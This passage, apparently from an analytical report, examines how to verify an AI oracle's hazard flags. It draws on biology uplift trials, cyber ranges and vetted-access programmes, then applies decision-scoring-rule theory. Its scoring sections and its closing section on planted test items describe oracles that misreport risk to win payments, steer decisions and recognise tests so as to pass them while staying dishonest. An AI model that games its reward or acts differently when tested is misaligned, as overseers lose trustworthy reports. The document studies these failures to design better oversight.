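The largest public trial of this kind tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in summer 2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

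Participants worked in a secure laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The stand-in for a dangerous pathogen was an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals but no protocols, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

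Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Taken alone, this result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or having any effect in between.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the tasks. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core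 tasks.

The control group is an advantage over a spot check. Without it, an observer might have attributed all four successes to the models, but five people succeeded with the internet alone. For a flagged answer, the same design would compare people who had read it with people who hadn't, to estimate H(released) and H(withheld) for one step in the sequence.

The trial left out most of the other steps. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. Also, nobody in the trial was trying to hurt people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The models they tested are now more than a year old.

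A trial's result can also depend on which step it measures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. An operator who ran only the computer trial would rate the hazard much higher than an operator who ran only the laboratory trial.

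Someone has to forecast whether laboratory success would lead to an outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the language-model group to finish the core tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%.

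Survey respondents also estimated the probability that in 2028 people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After respondents learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. Even a fivefold improvement in the laboratory would therefore raise the forecast of actual harm to only a little more than double the original median. The forecast also depends on things that no laboratory trial measured.

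Trials like this are slow for an operator with hundreds of flags to check. METR (2026), an AI-evaluation organisation, put the cost of this one at $1.9 million, with four people working on it for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and one of the trial's senior authors, suggests running such trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. He points out that this makes sense only if a developer can reverse a release. A company can restrict access to a model it still controls, but an operator can't take back an answer once people have read it.

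### Attacking a simulated network

A tester can run a computer attack in a cyber range, a simulated network built for this purpose. The harm appears quickly and is easy to trace, and the tester can undo it by resetting the machines, so a range avoids most of the problems with scoring a public release.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has not released to the public, was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks) from start to finish. An operator could test flagged attack instructions on a similar range. A working attack would show that the instructions are technically sound, but not whether anyone would use them or how much damage they would do to a hospital or a bank.

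The result also depends on which defences the tester includes. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test on 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each flaw, and it produced a working attack in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4%. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in two. But every attempt began with a crash that somebody had already found, and the test left out the browser's sandbox and other protections, so 72.4% isn't the probability that an attack on an ordinary user would work.

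### Giving vetted users a less restricted model

In 2026, several companies began giving approved users capabilities that they withheld from the public. This is the closest thing to a large-scale restricted release of flagged answers.

OpenAI announced its programme in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who had passed identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It was also offering those in the highest tiers a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with about 50 organisations, which used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. It invited about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In September, Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon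 model from the public and limited who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic has reported that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. By October, its count was at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that these came from only 33 organisations. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, but organisations that had found many flaws may have been more willing to report. OpenAI claims that one of its systems had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 high-severity and critical flaws, according to TestingCatalog.

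All these figures measure benefits. To check hazard flags, an operator would need to know how many of the answers given to approved users would have been blocked in the public version, and how many of those led to harm. The published figures include neither number.

Glasswing produced some evidence about a related kind of flag. Mythos Preview rates the severity of each flaw it finds, based on how much damage an attacker could do with it. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

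A smaller comparison was less favourable. Help Net Security reports figures from Echo, a software supply-chain company, on 27 published flaws with entries in the standard public catalogue. Mythos Preview's severity rating differed from the independent one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. Only one of the model's eight "critical" ratings was upheld. In one case, the software's maintainers reduced the rating to "low" because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, which the model hadn't taken into account.

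The reviewed flaws probably weren't a random sample, so neither result gives the error rate for the 23,019 candidates that Mythos Preview had found. The results for another set of reports were much worse. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and is openly sceptical of the project. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier also objected that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account, and called the company's refusal to release details "a big problem".

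### Why vetted users can't stand in for the public

A company approves users because it thinks they are unlikely to do harm. If they do none, the approval process may have worked, but the result is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had access.

If 1,000 approved users caused no harm, this would rule out a harm rate above about 0.3% among people like them. But if one person in 100,000 would misuse the answer, a public of ten million would include 100 such people, and the vetting is meant to keep them out of the trial. Weighting the results can't correct for this, because those people had no chance of taking part.

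Approved users have also given their names and know that the company may be watching, so they might behave differently with an anonymous copy of the answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes that OpenAI may restrict its permissive models where it can't see the user or the purpose. Skill matters too, since a professional might get an attack working where most of the public would fail, or notice a danger that a beginner would miss.

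Vetted access can still show that an answer is safe for a particular kind of reader. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that the company used open-weight models instead. The block was a false alarm for those readers, but giving the same help to an attacker might have been a serious mistake. An operator could therefore use vetted trials to replace one flag for everybody with separate flags for different groups of readers.

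A restricted trial may also fail to keep outsiders out. Within about two weeks of Glasswing's launch, Bloomberg reported that a group on a private Discord channel had gained access to Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, the group got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors, and someone employed at a contractor appeared to be involved. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that contractor's systems. Fortune (2026) wrote that the group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. This is weak evidence of how other outsiders would use it.

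The expected harm of a restricted trial has to include the risk of a leak. If an answer could do a million units of harm and the trial has a 1% chance of leaking it, the expected harm is up to 10,000 units. To stay within the earlier cap of one unit, the trial could have at most a one-in-a-million chance of a leak. Vetted readers therefore don't solve the problem for the worst category. The biology trial avoided it by using a stand-in virus, but a trial with a stand-in can't test the flagged answer itself.

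### Releasing an answer after the danger has passed

Sometimes an operator can wait before releasing an answer, as software researchers do with newly discovered flaws. By convention, they publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that is sooner, so that users have time to update.

Late publication lets outsiders check whether the flaw was real, but not what earlier publication would have done. If publishing the flaw had a 0.6 chance of causing harm before the fix and has a 0.01 chance afterwards, late publication will make a correct flag of 0.6 look like a false alarm.

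By November 2026, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 published flaws and knew of only two that attackers had used. We can't infer from this how many attacks would have followed if Anthropic had published every flaw on the day it found it, because developers could have fixed many of the flaws before publication and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. VulnCheck nevertheless takes the count as evidence against the claim that such flaws are very dangerous.

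The danger may also take a long time to pass. Anthropic's public list contained 37,966 findings in early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. More than 1,600 were duplicates, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, withholding those findings didn't stop others from discovering the flaws. An attacker could have found them too, so H(withheld) may have been nonzero for each of them.

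## Can a scoring rule make honest flags pay when withheld answers go unscored?

When an answer is too dangerous to release or even to try under restriction, the operator has no outcome to score its flag against but must still decide what score the oracle gets for it. Even a score of zero can lead the oracle to flag everything or to flag nothing.

With a well-chosen scoring rule, the oracle gains most by flagging exactly the answers that the operator would want to withhold, and the operator never has to release a flagged answer. It is harder to get an honest *probability* for a flagged answer, because a lone oracle has an incentive to report it accurately only if the answer might be released.

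These results come from economists and computer scientists who study how companies choose between investments or job candidates. We applied them to hazard flags ourselves, and the numerical examples about flags are also ours.

### What should a withheld answer earn?

Suppose the operator releases an answer only if the oracle reports a probability of harm below 0.1. Let *r* be the reported probability, *q* the oracle's real estimate, and *H* the outcome of release (1 for harm, 0 for none).

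One plan is to penalize the oracle for its errors. A released answer scores −(*H* − *r*)², where *H* is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and *r* is the risk the oracle reported. A withheld answer scores 0. Even an honest report then loses points on average, unless the oracle is certain what will happen. An honest report of a 1% risk loses about 0.01 on average, while flagging the answer loses nothing, so the oracle does best by flagging everything.

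The operator could instead pay 1 − (*H* − *r*)² for each released answer, which is the quadratic rule from earlier. If the operator scored every answer, adding 1 to each payment would change nothing. Here it makes release profitable. Suppose the oracle believes that an answer has a 0.5 chance of causing harm. If it reports 0.5, the operator withholds the answer and the oracle earns 0. If it reports 0.09, the operator releases the answer and the oracle earns, on average,

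0.5 × (1 − 0.91²) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.09²) ≈ 0.58.

Even an oracle that was certain of harm would earn 0.17 by reporting 0.09. It does best by never flagging anything.

The two plans differ only in what a withheld answer earns compared with a released one. If we add 1 to every payment in the first plan, released answers earn the same as in the second plan, and withheld answers earn 1 instead of 0. The operator can also choose something in between:

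| Payment for a withheld answer | Answers the oracle flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.80 | Those with a risk above about 24% |
| 0.91 | Those with a risk above 10% |
| 0.95 | Those with a risk above about 5% |
| 1 | Those with any risk at all |

The figure of 0.91 comes from comparing the oracle's possible scores on each side of the threshold. If *q* is below 0.1, an honest report scores 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.91. If *q* is above 0.1, the best report that still gets the answer released is just under 0.1, which scores about 0.99 − 0.8*q*, less than 0.91. So the oracle gains by flagging an answer exactly when the answer's risk is above 10%.

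The operator therefore gets an honest yes or no without scoring any withheld answers. But flags of 0.11 and 0.99 both earn 0.91, so the oracle has no reason to report the right number. The operator would need that number to decide which withheld answers to test in a sealed laboratory, for example, or to reconsider the threshold.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, show that this limit is general. For any given way of turning reports into decisions, they describe every payment rule under which an expert can do no better than report honestly. Under all of these rules, the expert's average payment can't depend on its forecasts for actions the decision-maker will not take. They call a rule "quasi-strictly proper" if misreporting on actions that might be taken lowers the expert's average payment, but misreporting on the others does not necessarily do so. Paying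 0.91 for withheld answers gives a rule of this kind.

### Steering the decision toward the better-paid forecast

Othman and Sandholm identified the underlying problem in 2010: an expert whose forecasts affect a decision can choose which forecast gets scored. They proved that if the decision-maker always makes the same choice after the same report, no payment rule gives the expert a strict incentive to be honest about every action.

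*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert earns more by lying. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. Experts take turns revising a public forecast, and the company pays each one for improving the forecast for the investment it makes. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.

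If this expert reports honestly, the company invests in wind. The expert hasn't improved the wind forecast, so the payment is zero. The expert can instead falsely claim that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

An operator would run into this problem if it paid a second oracle to improve on the first one's flags. Suppose the first oracle reports a risk of 0.05 for an answer and the second believes the risk is 0.5. If the second oracle reports 0.5, the operator withholds the answer and there is nothing to score. If it reports 0.09, the operator releases the answer, and the second oracle earns 0.034 on average for moving the flag closer to the truth. The second oracle therefore gains from raising the flag only if the answer is still released.

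### Giving every answer some chance of release

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can give experts a strict reason to be honest about every action only if every action has a positive chance of being taken, a condition economists call "full support".

Suppose the operator never releases an answer flagged at 0.6 or 0.9. To penalize an oracle that believes the risk is 0.6 for reporting 0.9, the scoring rule must give a 0.6 flag a higher score than a 0.9 flag. To penalize an oracle that believes the risk is 0.9 for reporting 0.6, it must do the opposite. The rule can't do both, because there will never be an observed outcome to distinguish the two cases.

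There is a narrow exception for a single expert. For example, the operator could always withhold an answer after a flag of exactly 1, as long as a flag of 0.999 left some chance of release. Chen and colleagues doubt that such exceptions are useful in practice.

Full support is also enough, if the operator adjusts the payments. With a release probability of *e*, the operator pays nothing if the draw withholds the answer, and otherwise pays

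(1/*e*) × [1 − (*H* − *r*)²].

The oracle receives this with probability *e*, so its average payment is

*e* × (1/*e*) × [1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²] = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

The release probability cancels out, so the oracle's expected score is the same as if the operator released and scored every answer, and the best report is still *q*.

Suppose the operator releases every answer with a reported risk below 0.1 and a random 5% of the others, then divides each released answer's score by its chance of release. An oracle that estimates the risk at 0.5 scores 0.75 on average for reporting 0.5, compared with 0.58 for reporting 0.09. Without the division, the honest report would score only 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.04.

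Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions least likely to be graded. To prevent this, the assistant has to give every question some chance of being graded and make the unlikely ones count for more.

The drawback is that the rewards become very uneven. The honest oracle averages 0.75 by receiving 15 in one case out of 20 and nothing in the other 19. The theorem assumes that experts care only about averages, but an oracle that disliked risk might well prefer the lie, which always earns something. Uneven rewards also slow training. An operator would need about 1,500 answers with each report to show that honest reports of 0.5 earn more on average than reports of 0.09, with a difference twice its standard error.

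Lower release probabilities make this worse. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that there is no upper limit on what a decision-maker might have to pay if the probability of taking some action can be arbitrarily close to zero. An operator who cut the release probability to one in a million, as the earlier cap on expected losses required for the worst hazards, would owe up to a million units if the draw released such an answer.

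The operator can make the scores less uneven by scoring withheld answers too. In one version of Chen and colleagues' general formula, every answer scores 1 − *r*², released or not, plus (2*r* − 1)/*e* if release leads to harm. The average scores are the same as before. An honest flag of 0.5 now always scores 0.75, but an honest flag of 0.9 still scores 0.19 in most cases and 16.19 in about one case out of 22, so scores remain uneven for the most severe flags.

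### Keeping the promise to release

The payments work only if the operator carries out the random releases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker who learns that an action is undesirable must still risk taking it, and that a promise to do so may not be credible. This is a serious weakness for hazard flags. If the oracle reports a 0.99 chance that a pathogen recipe will cause an outbreak, and the draw selects the recipe for release, most operators would refuse to release it, and many people would say they were right.

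The oracle's incentives change if it expects the operator to veto releases. In the example with a risk of 0.5, an honest report scores 0.75 on average if the operator always honours the draw, but only 0.375 if the operator vetoes half of the selected releases. Reporting 0.09 scores 0.58 on average in either case. Lying therefore scores better on average once the oracle expects the operator to veto more than about 22% of the selected releases.

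The operator doesn't have to announce the exact release probability beforehand. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that forecasters need only trust that every action has a positive chance of being chosen. After reading an especially alarming flag, the operator could set the release probability at 0.1%, then divide the payment by 0.001 if the draw released the answer. But a veto after the draw would make that probability wrong, as it did in the spot check.

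Bluffing wouldn't work for long either. If an operator claimed to release 5% of flagged answers but released none, an expert who believed the claim would report honestly. But an oracle that learned from its rewards would receive zero for every flag, just as it did under the plan that led it to flag nothing.

### Giving the oracle a share of the result

An operator who won't release even a randomly chosen few of the flagged answers can pay for good results instead of accurate forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest offering one expert a percentage of the profit and asking only which action to take. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out what such payments can achieve when the decision-maker always follows the expert's recommendation.

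Suppose the operator gains 1 unit from each released answer, loses 10 units if the answer causes harm, and gets 0 from a withheld answer. A harmless release then yields 1 and a harmful one yields −9. If the probability of harm is *q*, a release yields 1 − 10*q* on average, which is positive when *q* is below 0.1 and negative when it is above. An oracle that receives 1% of the operator's result gains 0.01 from a harmless release, loses 0.09 from a harmful one, and gets nothing for a withheld answer. It therefore does best by flagging an answer exactly when it believes harm is more than 10% likely. The operator doesn't need to score withheld answers, because the value of withholding is already known.

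The payment of 0.91 in the first example works for the same reason. If the oracle reports 0.05 and the operator releases the answer, the oracle gets 0.9975 if the answer is harmless and 0.0975 if it isn't. These payments differ by 0.9, while the operator's results differ by 10, so the oracle in effect holds a 9% share. A report of 0 would give it a 10% share, and a report just under 0.1 would give it about 8%. The oracle takes a larger share when it is more confident that an answer is harmless, and the operator can work out the oracle's risk estimate from that share.

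Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some marginal cases, every suitable payment rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares. An expert offered shares at rising prices will stop buying when the next one costs more than it expects a share to pay, and where it stops reveals what it thinks the recommended action is worth. The operator can't strictly reward it for revealing anything else about the outcome without also giving it a reason to recommend worse actions. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes and a bad action has only one possible outcome. Under the quadratic rule used in the solar example, an expert earns 0.25 on average for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one, because the bad one's outcome is easier to predict.

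Shares can't be used to tell how dangerous a withheld answer is, because every withheld answer is worth 0 to the operator. So the oracle values a share in an answer with an 11% risk the same as a share in one with a 99% risk.

Paying for results also helps when the same oracle writes the answers. Under the quadratic rule, the oracle in the earlier example earned most by raising its answer's risk from 30% to 95%. Othman and Sandholm devised a rule that, applied to flags, makes the quadratic payment but deducts one unit if harm follows. The original answer would then earn 0.49, the revision with a 10% risk 0.81, and the dangerous revision almost nothing. The deduction doesn't depend on the flag, so an honest flag still earns the most for any given answer. An operator who releases answers at random to score their flags could make the same deduction before dividing the payment by the release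 probability.

### What a share can't correct

A share of the operator's gains and losses gives the oracle a reason to act on its beliefs, even if they are wrong. Suppose it estimates that each of 100 harmless-looking answers has a 30% chance of being dangerous, when the true chance is 1%. It expects each release to lose the operator 2 units, so it flags all 100 answers. Releasing them would have gained the operator 90 units on average and increased the oracle's own reward, but the oracle never finds this out, because every withheld answer earns zero, as it expected. As with retraining, only the opposite error, clearing a dangerous answer, gets corrected.

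The operator also has to put a number on each harm. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) objects that people often struggle to specify what they want this way, and that an outcome might change the decision-maker's preferences or ability to report them honestly. An oracle rewarded with a share of the operator's reported satisfaction would gain from an answer that made the operator report great satisfaction, whatever else the answer did.

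A smaller penalty also leads the oracle to release riskier answers. If the operator caps the loss from a harmful release at 4 units instead of 9, the oracle will release answers with risks of up to 20%. For a harm of a million units, almost any practical cap would lead the oracle to release answers that are far too risky.

An oracle might also have its own reasons for wanting people to read its answers. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who care about what the decision-maker decides, and proposes compensating them for what they lose when the decision goes against their preference. If an oracle with a 1% share places a value of 0.01 on being read, as much as its reward for a harmless release, it will clear answers with risks of up to 20%. Rewarding it with 0.01 for each withheld answer would bring the threshold back to 10%, but the operator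 would first have to know how much the oracle values being read.

Consulting several oracles adds another restriction. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that, in general, no expert may hold a position that pays when the decision-maker's project fails. The operator therefore couldn't hire a critic that profits when a released answer causes harm, because the critic would gain by letting dangerous releases go ahead. The operator also couldn't pay critics according to how far they changed its mind, because a critic with nothing useful to add might earn as much as one whose evidence stopped a disaster.

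### Making two flaggers compete

Hudson proposes a way to get honest forecasts without specifying what each outcome is worth. Two or more forecasters consider the same decision, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the decision toward an action that is easier to predict, everyone's accuracy improves, so its own score doesn't.

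For hazard flags, the operator would have two flaggers examine each answer and would release the answer if the *lower* of the two flags was below 0.1. This is Hudson's "optimistic" decision rule, under which the most favourable forecast for each action counts. A withheld answer earns both flaggers 0. For an answer that both know to have a 0.5 risk, the average scores are:

| Flagger A reports | Flagger B reports | Decision | A's score | B's score |
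|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | Release | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | Release | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | Release | 0.17 | −0.17 |

If only one flagger understates the risk, it loses to the honest one. If both understate it, either can gain by switching to an honest report. They also can't gain as a pair by agreeing to lie, since whatever one wins the other loses.

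Competition also discourages false alarms. If both flaggers report 0.9 for an answer they know has a 1% risk, either can switch to 0.01, get the answer released and score about 0.79. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes its preferred action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike achieves this.

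The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In practice, one of two flaggers might know more than the other, and can then benefit from a harmful release. Suppose A knows that an answer has a 0.9 risk, while B mistakenly reports 0.05. Because the lower flag decides, the operator releases the answer, and A's accurate flag scores 0.72 on average.

Hudson also considers averaging the forecasts, which would at least let A's warning count. But A would then gain by weakening the warning. If A reports 0.9, the average is 0.475 and the operator withholds the answer, so A earns nothing. If A reports 0.14, the average is 0.095, the operator releases the answer, and A expects to earn 0.14. The solar expert and the reviewing oracle had the same incentive.

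Averaging the flaggers' reports can also leave a false alarm in place. If both flaggers report 0.9 for a harmless answer, neither can bring the average below 0.1 alone. Hudson's proof for averaging avoids this problem because a forecaster can also make the alternative look worse. Here the alternative is to withhold the answer, and a flagger can't make that look worse because the operator already knows it is harmless.

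### What competition reveals about withheld answers

Competition between flaggers gives them only a weak reason to be honest about actions that nobody takes. If both know that an answer has a 0.2 risk, one can report 0.25 without losing anything, because the operator withholds the answer either way.

The threat of a challenge from A limits how far B can safely exaggerate. If B reports 0.9 for the same answer, A can report 0.09, get the answer released, and earn 0.48 for being much closer to the truth. But if A does challenge B, the operator releases an answer with twice the acceptable risk.

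Hudson describes a stricter decision rule under which the decision-maker always takes an action the forecasters disagree about, if one exists. In theory, this makes the forecasters honest about every action, but Hudson warns that even slight errors or noise would make the choice effectively random. It would be reckless for an operator to use this rule, because disagreement between two flaggers about how dangerous an answer was would become the reason to release it.

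A more useful result lets the operator release answers at random without releasing the worst ones. Suppose the operator releases 5% of the answers flagged between 0.1 and 0.3 and none of those flagged higher. With a single oracle, the scoring rule would not constrain the higher flags. Hudson shows that when two flaggers with the same knowledge compete, the decision-maker in equilibrium acts as it would if it knew the true probabilities. The flags between 0.1 and 0.3 are then accurate, and every answer flagged above 0.3 has a risk above 0.3, though the operator still doesn't learn whether that risk is 0.4 or 0.95.

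Suppose both flaggers reported 0.9 for an answer with a 0.2 risk. Either could switch to 0.2, which would give the answer a 5% chance of release and that flagger a chance to beat the other. The operator doesn't have to divide the payments by the release probability, so it avoids the rare and enormous payments of the earlier scheme.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. The training method deliberately let the forecasting model learn from its influence on the decision.

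Without competition, the model learned to steer the decision-maker toward predictable actions. It became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's utility stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's utility kept improving.

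In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Making two forecasts from the same model compete removed this behavior faster and more completely than just taking away the incentive to steer.

Most of these simulations gave every action some chance of being taken, so they don't closely resemble a rule that always withholds flagged answers. The closest one was a check where the decision-maker never took an action with below-median predicted utility. Hudson reports no major change in the results.

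### Would a trained oracle respond to these payments?

The theorems apply to an expert that already has beliefs and wants the highest average payment. Such an expert can be honest but badly mistaken. If it believes a harmless answer has a risk of 0.3, its honest flag is 0.3.

Releasing answers at random and dividing each payment by the release probability can also correct the oracle's belief about the risk. If the true risk is 0.01, flags of 0.3 will earn 0.91 on average and flags of 0.01 will earn 0.99. Training responds to the payments the oracle receives, whatever it expected to earn, so it will tend to lower the flags. Dividing by a release probability of 5% is equivalent to counting each released outcome 20 times, which was the correction for training on randomly released answers. Paying the oracle a share of the operator's result doesn't correct its beliefs about answers that nobody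 releases.

Whether a trained oracle would learn to game its payments depends on how the operator trains it. Under reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, the oracle could learn to give the profitable report of 0.09 by trial and error, without reasoning about the payment rule. Some evidence suggests that learning systems can respond to the better rules too. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated several agents that each held part of the relevant information and had to forecast the results of different actions. The agents learned to solve the problem when they were paid by strictly proper decision scoring rules.

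If the operator instead trains the oracle only to match the outcomes of released answers, training doesn't directly reward it for influencing the release decision. Hudson notes that a model trained on past data might still start exploiting its influence once people use it to make decisions.

Even without such manipulation, the flags could be uninformative. Suppose the oracle first gives a certain kind of answer a risk of 0.05, when the true risk is 0.5. The operator releases these answers, harm follows half of them, and training gradually raises the flag. Once the flag reaches 0.1, the operator stops releasing the answers and no longer observes their outcomes. The flag then stays close to 0.1, as it would if the true risk were 0.99.

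## What can be checked without releasing anything?

An operator who never releases a flagged answer can still compare the flags with other evidence, mainly past hazards, experts' verdicts, other oracles' reports, and bounds calculated from theories about what a release might do. Each of these can expose bad flags, but each needs an assumption that connects it to real harm, and the operator can't confirm that assumption for the withheld answers.

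| Substitute | What it measures | What must be true for it to indicate real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | Whether the flags pick out hazards that testers already know | New hazards resemble the known ones, and the oracle treats test items like real answers |
| Expert labels | Whether the flags match a panel's or a policy's verdict | The experts can recognise the hazard |
| Agreement between oracles | Whether one oracle's flags help to predict another's | The oracles don't make the same mistakes |
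| Reasoned bounds | The highest risk under any theory that is still plausible | The true theory is among those considered |

### Asking about old discoveries

In a known-answer test, the tester already knows what followed. One version uses a model trained only on text written before a certain date and asks it to flag discoveries made in the years after.

Suppose the tester collects 200 discoveries from one decade, 20 of which led to serious harm. The model flags 30 of them, including 16 of the harmful ones. So 53% of its flags are correct, and it catches 80% of the harmful discoveries. The operator couldn't calculate either figure for the thousand answers. The tester can because scientists and editors released these discoveries long before the model existed, so its flags didn't affect which outcomes anyone observed.

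The results still depend on the time limit T. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939, and the first atomic bombs killed people in August 1945. A flag on their paper would be a false alarm if T is one year and a correct warning if T is seven. We can also observe only H(released) from history. Other groups were already bombarding uranium with neutrons, so someone else would probably have discovered fission soon even if Hahn and Strassmann had not published.

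The collection needs to include alarming discoveries that did no known harm, or a model that flags everything alarming will get a perfect score. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus made it kill even vaccinated mice. Many people feared that someone would do the same to smallpox, but no known attack has followed.

Historical collections are also incomplete because they contain only what earlier scientists and governments were willing to publish. A discovery that a government kept secret has no public outcome.

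### Hindsight in the training data

The model may know more about later events than the tester intends. An old book may have a modern preface, or a scanned document may have the wrong date. Suppose the model has picked up the consequences of half the harmful discoveries this way and could foresee only 40% of the rest. It would catch

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%

of the harmful discoveries, although its real foresight is 40%. A tester can look for leaks by asking the model about famous events after the cutoff date, but a model that can't name the events may still have absorbed their lessons.

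The tester's choice of questions can also leak information. A model with a 1930 cutoff might suspect a particular refrigerant just because the tester asked about it. To avoid this, the tester could draw discoveries at random from all the patents or papers of a given year, but would need a large sample to include a few disasters.

An early cutoff also produces a weaker model, because there is much less text to train on. The tester is then grading a different system from the operator's oracle. A good result would show that a certain kind of training can produce foresight about hazards, but the operator's oracle could still have poor judgment or report dishonestly. A later cutoff gives a stronger model but leaves less time for consequences to appear. With a cutoff in late 2023, the longest possible follow-up is about three years.

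### Planting known hazards

An operator can test the oracle by mixing items whose hazard is already known in with the real ones. For example, the operator might write two versions of a recipe for a well-understood poison, one that works and one with a crucial step disabled. A good oracle should rate them differently, while one that reacts only to alarming vocabulary will give both the same flag.

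If an oracle fails such a test, for example by clearing a working recipe for a known nerve agent, the operator has strong evidence that its flags are unreliable without releasing anything. Passing is weaker evidence that the flags are reliable, because the oracle may have read about the agent in a textbook.

The oracle may also recognise the test. Suppose a dishonest oracle flags only 10% of the real hazards it finds. It recognises 80% of the planted items and flags all of those. Its score on planted hazards is

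0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%,

against a true rate of 10%. Armstrong's random checks of accuracy avoid this problem, but here the only items with known labels are the ones the tester prepared, and the oracle may be able to tell them from ordinary ones.

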